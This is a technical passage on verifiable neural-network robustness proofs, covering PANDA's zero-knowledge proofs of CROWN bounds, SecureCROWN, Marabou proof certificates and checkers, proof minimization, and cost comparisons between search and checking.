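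For larger matrices, the sum on the right-hand side has n terms, and each such round halves the number of terms. With n = 1,024, ten rounds are enough. A full zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers the owner sends, which would otherwise leak information about the weights.

### Sign splits and matching intervals

The ReLU step splits the coefficients into positive and negative parts, and no matrix equation can enforce this split. For example, the coefficient of h3 in y = 0.4 - h3 is -1. An owner who put -1 in the positive part could use the lower line of h3 with slope 0 and wrongly conclude that y ≥ 0.4. The two parts would still add up to -1, so checking their sum would not detect the error.

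PANDA handles this with a public table that lists every possible fixed-point value x next to ReLU(x). The owner proves that each coefficient and its positive part form a row of the table, and that the coefficient and its negative part do too once both signs are reversed. The pair (-1, -1) is not in the table, so the false split fails.

PANDA also uses lookups when it rounds, to prove that a number lies in a permitted range. For example, 0.75 × 0.33 becomes 75 × 33 = 2,475 at scale 10,000. Returning to scale 100 gives 24, with a remainder of 75. The owner also commits to the remainder and proves that 2,475 = 100 × 24 + 75 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. PANDA confirms the relaxation lines with other lookups and equations, using the four-point lemma for sigmoid and tanh.

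All these proofs could be valid even if the final bound were false. At c = 0.4, the owner could prove that the backward pass for z gives [-0.5, 0.5] and separately prove that a certain line is the chord over [-0.5, 0.2]. Both statements are true, but together they lead to the false bound of 0.114.

PANDA therefore requires each relaxation line to be built from the interval that the earlier backward pass produced. When two proofs use the same value, both must refer to the same commitment, or the owner must prove that the two committed values are equal. The same rule applies to weights and intermediate matrices.

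This replaces the containment test with strict equality, which is safe here because the proofs concern integers and need no tolerance. It also prevents the owner from using a tighter interval from another method, or one widened for safety. Proving containment instead, with a range lookup for each limit, would allow wider intervals.

### Measurements

Zhong and colleagues ran each test on a single processor core. These are mean times for networks that classify handwritten digits:

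| Hidden layers | Activation | CROWN | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 neurons | ReLU | 0.00013 s | 22.8 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |
| 2 × 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 3 × 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 3 × 1,024 neurons | sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |

For the network with 2.9 million parameters (third row), verifying the proof takes about 22 times as long as running CROWN, and producing it takes about 500 times as long. At this rate, proofs for 100 images take more than six hours. Anyone who has the weights would do better to rerun CROWN, so PANDA's benefit is privacy rather than speed.

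Matrix products take up little of the proving time. In a separate breakdown for the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, proving took 107 seconds on average over five properties. Lookups took 66 seconds, commitments 16 and matrix products 8.5. Most of the rest was ordinary computation, including the CROWN run. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, lookups took 97 percent of the proving time. Matrix products take nearly all the time in a CROWN run, but in PANDA the sign splits and range checks take far longer than the matrix products.

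### What a PANDA proof leaves open

PANDA proves that the fixed-point calculation followed its rules. Zhong and colleagues have only experimental evidence that its 14-bit rounding is sound. PANDA's output bounds differed from CROWN's by about 0.01 percent on the largest ReLU network, by 2.5 percent for sigmoid, and by 6.3 percent for tanh. PANDA certified every property that CROWN had certified.

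However, the PANDA experiment used only properties that CROWN had already certified. It shows that rounding did not lose any of these proofs, but it could not have revealed the case that matters for soundness, where PANDA certifies a property that CROWN does not.

The measured program also leaves out the zero-knowledge layer. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding it would increase proving time by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the current code to protect confidential weights. Even the full protocol reveals the number of layers and their widths, although an owner could disguise these by adding dummy layers and weights.

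The proof also applies only to the committed network, so a user needs separate evidence that this is the network being used. The owner also decides which proofs to publish, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could, for instance, show certificates only for images on which the network does well.

### FairProof and Azkaban

PANDA's predecessor, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), certifies a network's fairness without revealing its weights. Local fairness means that the prediction for a person stays the same when sensitive attributes such as race or gender change, and *FairProof* reduces this to a robustness problem. But its method enumerates the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

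Zhong and colleagues compared the two systems on a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. The code for FairProof's preparatory phase was never public, so they wrote their own version.

| System | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 66.0 s | 0.02 s | 19 kB |
| PANDA | 34.9 s | 1.21 s | 4 MB |

FairProof's proof is much smaller and faster to verify, but all five attempts to run it on the digit network with 20 hidden neurons failed. Four ran for more than an hour without finishing, and one needed more than 512 GiB of memory.

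Azkaban (Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses PANDA's rounding problem. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses interval analysis of the fixed-point calculation to prove that the bounds remain sound despite rounding. They say that PANDA's proofs are much smaller than Azkaban's and faster to produce, but give no figures for this comparison. They also suggest that Azkaban's analysis could be adapted to PANDA.

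Azkaban does not use CROWN. It proves the steps of DeepZono, which encloses a layer's values in a *zonotope*. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between -1 and 1. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives the example

x₁ = 1 - 0.5ε₁ - 0.5ε₃, x₂ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂.

Each value lies in [0, 2], so intervals alone would put the sum in [0, 4]. The ε₁ terms cancel in the zonotope, so the sum lies in [1, 3].

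The same effect helps in the example network. Write the input as x = ε₁. Over [-1, 1], h1 lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and h2 lies between -0.5x and -0.5x + 0.5. As zonotopes these become

h1 = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂, h2 = -0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃.

Then z = 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which gives the same interval as CROWN, [-0.5, 0.5]. DeepZono needs no backward passes, but the band around each unstable ReLU still depends on that neuron's interval. A zero-knowledge proof for DeepZono has to link each interval to the step that produced it, as PANDA does.

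### SecureCROWN: keeping the input secret too

In PANDA, the checker knows the input. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a protocol for cases where the input is also private, such as a patient's medical data. The network's owner and the input's owner run CROWN together without seeing each other's data, and only the input's owner learns the final bound.

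The two parties split every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, modulo 2⁶⁴. Each party can add shared numbers on its own. To multiply them, the parties exchange masked values, using random numbers that a trusted dealer prepared in advance.

Neither party may learn whether a neuron is active, so the protocol can't choose relaxation lines case by case. It uses a single formula for the slope instead:

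ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(-l) + 0.0001).

This slope is close to 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and close to the chord's slope for an unstable one. The small constant prevents division by zero. The lower line has the same slope, as in Fast-Lin, so SecureCROWN loses the benefit of CROWN's adaptive rule.

The constant also makes slopes slightly too small, which puts the upper lines slightly too low. In the example network, the formula gives the bound y ≥ c - 0.4999, while the true minimum is c - 0.5. At c = 0.49995, SecureCROWN would report a proof of a false property. In tests on eight networks, Song and colleagues got the same verdict as ordinary CROWN for every image. On one network, the verdicts still matched when they raised the constant to 0.1. The error therefore seems to matter only for bounds very close to zero, but the protocol does not correct it.

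A run took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the size of the network and the speed of the connection. For the largest network, which has ten layers of 200 neurons, the parties exchanged 604 MB and needed 31 GB of random data from the dealer.

SecureCROWN protects the data of both parties, but its security proof assumes that they follow the protocol, even if they try to learn more than they should. A network owner who alters a share can change the result, and the input's owner gets a number but no proof to show anyone else. PANDA, by contrast, is meant for a checker who does not trust the network's owner.

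## Checking time compared with the optimized verifier run

A checker that repeats plain CROWN does as much work as the verifier that ran it. Checking takes less time than the original run when the verifier searched for its slopes, because the checker runs each backward pass only once, with the final slopes. How much less depends mainly on whether the search also changed the intermediate neuron bounds.

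### Counting multiplications

Products of coefficients and weight matrices account for nearly all the arithmetic, so counting their multiplications is enough. In a network with m layers of n neurons and n inputs, a pass from one neuron in layer k multiplies its coefficients by k - 1 weight matrices, each with n² entries. Layer k has n neurons with two passes each, so it takes 2(k - 1)n³ multiplications. The sum over all layers is m(m - 1)n³, consistent with the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN.

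Checking takes far less computation with IBP intervals. IBP needs two multiplications per weight, or 2mn² in total, and the final pass for one property adds about mn².

For the network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, computing all hidden intervals takes about 5.4 billion multiplications, and one final pass takes about 2.9 million. With IBP intervals, the whole calculation takes 8.7 million.

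Now let the producer tune its slopes for 100 gradient steps. Assume that a step costs about three passes, one to compute the bound and two for the gradient. If the steps tune only the slopes of the final pass, they add

100 × 3 × 2.9 million ≈ 0.9 billion

multiplications. The checker skips these but still has to repeat the 5.4 billion for the hidden intervals, so it saves only about 14 percent. If the steps also tune the hidden intervals, every step repeats the passes for all hidden neurons, and the run costs about 300 times as much as the check.

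The following figures are calculations, not measurements. They are in billions of multiplications:

| Producer's run | Producer | Checker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain CROWN | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 100 steps on the final slopes, one property | 6.3 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| the same for nine rival classes | 13.3 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| one property, with IBP proving nine tenths of the neurons stable | 1.4 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
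| IBP intervals, 100 steps on the final slopes | 0.88 | 0.009 | 101 |
| 100 steps on all slopes | 1,637 | 5.4 | 301 |

The ratio is high when the producer spends its steps on the same passes that the checker has to repeat, and low when the hidden intervals take a lot of compute and the producer computes them only once. Three passes per step may be too high an estimate. Because the weights stay fixed, the gradient needs roughly one extra product for each product in the pass, which would reduce the ratio from 300 to about 200.

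Zhong and colleagues ran plain CROWN on a network of this size in 0.44 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, the check would take about half a second, and 100 optimization steps on all slopes would take more than two minutes.

Checking saves more computation with branch-and-bound, because the producer has to bound every branch it visits, while the checker bounds only the leaves. A tree with 230 leaves has 229 splits, so the producer bounds 459 branches. If it reuses fixed root intervals and takes 20 gradient steps in each branch, the branches require about 80 billion multiplications. The checker uses 0.7 billion for the leaves and 5.4 billion for the root intervals, so the run takes about 14 times as many multiplications as the check. With 100,000 leaves, the root intervals account for little of the total, and the ratio rises to about 118.

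### Which case the published runs describe

The illustrative α-CROWN run by Xu and colleagues had 200 iterations and updated the hidden intervals, so it is one of the computationally intensive searches. Luna is another because, according to LeCates and Wu, it repeats the full CROWN analysis at every step, including the passes for hidden neurons. Their experiments used 20 steps. By the same count as above, a 20-step run takes about 60 times as much computation as a check, and a 200-step run takes about 600 times as much.

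auto_LiRPA's default setting and the β-CROWN experiments are examples of the other case, because neither tunes the hidden intervals during the search. For these runs, a checker saves little on the root intervals and gains mainly from skipping the search in the branches. The multipliers hardly affect its cost, since β-CROWN with fixed multipliers has the same order of cost as CROWN.

Wang and colleagues describe the optimization as a few gradient steps per bound. With their better rule for choosing splits, they report these averages over 100 properties for each of three networks for small colour photographs:

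| Network | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.2 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | 78.3 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

A few hard properties dominate the first two averages. The time limit was one hour, so if each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts on Base add 108 seconds to its average. Under the same assumption, the other 97 properties averaged about 10.5 seconds, and the finished properties on Wide averaged about 6.4 seconds. These lower figures are the better comparison for a checker because a run that times out produces no proof to check. For the same reason, the average number of branches probably overstates the size of a typical proof.

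Wang and colleagues also list times for plain CROWN on seven other networks. The full β-CROWN search took between 8 and 211 times as long. The largest ratio was on a digit network, where CROWN took 0.1 seconds and proved 1 percent of the images robust, while β-CROWN took 21.1 seconds and proved 70.5 percent. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much time a check would save, because a checker would have to run one pass for every leaf and may use different hardware.

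### A checker on a slower processor

The ratios so far assume that both programs run at the same speed. But producers often use a graphics processor (GPU), while a small trusted checker may run on an ordinary processor (CPU), so a check can take longer than the search it confirms. On a convolutional network called ConvBig, Wang and colleagues report 43 seconds per image for plain CROWN on a CPU, and 15.3 seconds for the whole β-CROWN search with a GPU. The search verified 51.6 percent of the images, compared with 42.1 percent for plain CROWN.

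The penalty depends on the network. LeCates and Wu ran Luna on 40 CPU cores and on a machine with an Nvidia A100 GPU. For large image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the average time was 44.9 seconds on the CPU machine and 13.3 on the GPU machine. The true gap is wider, because the CPU average leaves out the larger networks, on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time. For the small ACAS Xu networks, used for aircraft collision avoidance, Luna took 1.4 seconds on the CPU machine and 3.9 on the GPU machine.

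Suppose the producer's GPU runs the passes 30 times as fast as the checker's processor. The check would take a tenth as long as the run if the producer tuned all slopes for 100 steps, but about 26 times as long if it tuned only the final slopes. Accounting for rounding errors can double the checker's work again, because the error formula needs the sums of the absolute products as well as the products.

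A checker can recover some of this time with Freivalds' test if the witness includes the matrix products.

### Marabou's proofs for learned bounds

Marabou provides measured times for a different kind of witness. It represents the network as linear equations and ReLU constraints, and searches with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. During the search it derives tighter limits for individual neurons. Later steps rely on these limits, so they have the same role as CROWN's hidden intervals.

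*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* explains how Marabou justifies these bounds. For every variable, Marabou keeps one vector for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. Each vector holds the weights for a sum of the network's equations that yields the bound. When a new bound follows from older ones, Marabou combines their vectors, so the checker doesn't have to retrace the intermediate steps. When a bound follows from a ReLU instead of an equation, Marabou records it as a separate lemma, with the rule it used and the vector for the bound it started from.

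In the example network at c = 0.6, the branch x ≥ 0 has h2 = 0 and h1 ≤ 1, so the equation z = h1 + h2 - 0.5 gives z ≤ 0.5. The ReLU rule then gives h3 ≤ 0.5. A counterexample must have y ≤ 0, which would make y + h3 at most 0.5, but the network's last equation sets y + h3 to 0.6. The vector for this leaf therefore has weight 1 for the last equation and 0 for all others. If the file listed z ≤ 0.2 instead, the checker would compute 0.5 from the vector and reject the lemma, as a CROWN checker does in the containment test.

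The vectors take up much more space than the slopes. Marabou uses three variables and two equations for each ReLU. The 2.9-million-parameter network would have about 10,000 variables and 6,145 equations, so storing two full vectors per variable would take 123 million numbers, or almost 1 GB in 64-bit format. Many of the entries may be zero, so storing only the nonzero ones could take less space.

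The 2022 experiments used 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties, and producing the certificates added 5.7 percent to its running time on average. The experiments ran without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7 percent does not include the time lost by leaving them out. Checking took less time than solving, by what the paper calls "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took either two thirds or one third of the solving time.

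The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. An external logic solver, cvc5, then showed that the result was correct for all 77, in less than 20 seconds per leaf, so the rejections were probably caused by rounding errors in the vectors. A CROWN checker can likewise pass the few neurons that fail the containment test to a slower, more precise method.

### The price of a formally verified checker

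*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2025) compares the speed of its formally verified, exact-arithmetic checker with that of Marabou's original C++ checker.

They tested both checkers on two sets of small networks, with 137 and 32 ReLUs. These are average times per problem:

| Networks | Solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
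| vehicle collision prediction | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as the search, and roughly 8,000 and 900 times as long as the C++ checker. Exact arithmetic explains only part of this slowdown. Desmartin and colleagues also attribute it to the use of lists, which make formal proofs easier but are slow for large vectors. Even the smaller slowdown, 900-fold, would more than cancel the 300-fold saving calculated for a fully tuned CROWN run.

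The test also included only proofs smaller than 5 MB, and Marabou ran without the lemmas it derives from ReLUs, although it needs those lemmas for larger problems. The Imandra program can process them, but its correctness proof did not yet cover them.

To check proofs from Picid, a later verifier based on Marabou, Isac and colleagues used an existing program, Carcara, which also calculates exactly but has no formal proof of its own correctness. These are average times for true properties, with Picid running on one core:

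| Benchmark | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 256 s | 173 s |
| control systems | 90 s | 80 s |
| sentence classification | 19 s | 50 s |
| handwritten digits | 58 s | 9 s |

An exact checker can thus be as fast as the search on some problems. Using 16 cores made the search faster but checking slower. On sentence classification, search time fell to 9 seconds and checking time rose to 70. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel workers prove similar facts separately, which makes the combined proof longer.

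In one control problem, Picid reported a proof although Marabou had found a counterexample. Picid's proof file had marked gaps at the steps Picid could not justify. These gaps showed where the search might have gone wrong, while a verdict alone would have given no warning.

### Removing bounds that the proof doesn't need

Marabou records each lemma as soon as it derives it, and many of them turn out to be irrelevant. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-step method for removing the irrelevant ones.

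The first step works backwards from each leaf. It computes the weighted sum that gives the contradiction, identifies the learned bounds (lemmas) the sum uses, and repeats this for the proofs of those lemmas. Any lemma it never reaches can be removed.

The second step uses the slack in the contradiction to remove lemmas. In the example above, y + h3 must equal 0.6 but can be at most 0.5. With the original limit h3 ≤ 1.5, the contradiction would disappear, so the proof needs the learned limit of 0.5. But at c = 2, y + h3 must equal 2, and the original limit is enough for a contradiction. The program tries removing the lemmas with the smallest effect first and removes as many as the slack allows.

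These are the averages before and after both steps, on a single CPU:

| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66 → 7.8 s |
| control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 13.8 → 2.6 s |
| handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |
| wine classification | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
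| robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 0.96 s |

On most benchmarks, the solving times include problems with counterexamples, while the checking times cover only proofs. On the digit benchmark, whose network has seven layers of 250 neurons, both times cover the same 104 true properties. Checking took longer than solving before minimization, and about a sixth of the solving time afterwards. Minimization also saves memory during the search, so fewer ACAS Xu runs ran out of memory and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 104.

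The same idea could shorten a CROWN check. If the final bound has slack, the producer can replace some tight hidden intervals with wider ones that the checker can confirm by interval arithmetic alone. In the example network at c = 0.8, IBP's interval for z is enough, so the checker doesn't need the two passes for z. The last hidden layer is the best place to start, since no other hidden interval depends on it. In the 2.9-million-parameter network, computing that layer's intervals takes 70 percent of the multiplications for hidden intervals. The number of these intervals the producer can widen depends on how much slack the final bound has for each property.

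### A second implementation as a cross-check

A user can also run a second verifier and compare the answers. Luna is a natural choice because it computes the same kind of bounds as auto_LiRPA in a separate codebase of about 20,000 lines of C++. It reads standard network and property files, so nobody has to design a witness format or modify the producer.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with 20 gradient steps each. On CPUs, Luna's output intervals were narrower on average on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two. Luna was faster on all 11. Some of the speed difference is probably start-up time, since auto_LiRPA never averaged less than 5.1 seconds, even on networks with only a few thousand parameters. On GPUs, Luna was usually two to three times as fast.

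This cross-check saves programming effort, but it takes more computation than checking a witness because Luna has to search for its own slopes. Running 20 steps on all slopes takes about 60 times as much computation as repeating the passes once.

If both programs report a proof, a coding error in just one of them is unlikely to explain the result. They can still share an error, because both use Torch for their matrix calculations, follow the same published equations, and use floating-point numbers without accounting for rounding. If both wrongly computed [-0.5, 0.2] as the interval for z in the example network, they would agree on the false bound of 0.114 at c = 0.4.

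Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two correct programs can return different bounds when their slopes differ. On one benchmark, Luna's average width was 12,073.43 and auto_LiRPA's was 12,067.97, which does not indicate an error in either. Two correct intervals for the same neuron must overlap, but checking for overlap would not catch the false interval [-0.5, 0.2], which overlaps the true one, [-0.5, 0.5], and just looks tighter. Luna's test suite checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's, and the false interval would pass that test too, because it lies inside IBP's [-0.5, 1.5].

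A real checker could be built on Luna. It would have to load the producer's slopes, run the passes once and apply the containment test. LeCates and Wu list options such as the analysis method, the time limit and the number of steps, but none for these functions. A developer would also have to disable the rule that keeps the tighter of two intervals, because it would keep a false interval if that were the tighter one.

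### Measured sizes and times

The table below lists the measurements for all these systems. Times are averages per problem unless noted otherwise, and a dash marks a missing value. The rows differ in networks, properties and hardware, so only the producer and checker times within a row are roughly comparable. In the TorchLean row, even those two times come from separate runs that proved different numbers of properties.

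No row compares an α-CROWN run that tuned its hidden intervals with a layer-by-layer check of the same intervals, so the 300-fold saving is calculated rather than measured.

| System and task | Witness | Producer | Checker | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, Base network | – | 118 s | – | GPU |
| auto_LiRPA, then Luna, ACAS Xu | none | 6.2 s | 1.4 s (new search) | 40 CPU cores |
| auto_LiRPA, then Luna, large image classifiers | none | 25 s | 13 s (new search) | A100 GPU |
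| TorchLean with tuned slopes, 30 digit properties in total | – | 8.4 s, 13 proved | 14.2 s, 6 proved | producer on CPU |
| APTPchecker, 54 problems proved by Marabou | – | – | 9 s | – |
| Marabou's checker, same 54 problems | – | – | 204 s | – |
| PANDA, 2.9 million parameters | 17 MB | 226 s (CROWN alone 0.44 s) | 9.6 s | one CPU core |
| FairProof, hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons | 19 kB | 66 s | 0.02 s | one CPU core |
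| Marabou 2022, ACAS Xu | – | 5.7% overhead | less than solving | – |
| Marabou 2025, ACAS Xu | 302,021 vectors | 266 s | 66 s | one CPU |
| the same, minimized | 52,890 vectors | 295 s | 7.8 s | one CPU |
| Marabou 2025, handwritten digits | 49,202 vectors | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | one CPU |
| the same, minimized | 8,820 vectors | 1,583 s | 266 s | one CPU |
| Marabou with Imandra, collision prediction | under 5 MB | 5.4 s | 24.6 s | – |
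| Marabou with Imandra, robot navigation | under 5 MB | 5.6 s | 26.7 s | – |
| Picid with Carcara, ACAS Xu | – | 256 s | 173 s | producer on one CPU core |
| Picid with Carcara, handwritten digits | – | 58 s | 9.3 s | producer on one CPU core |
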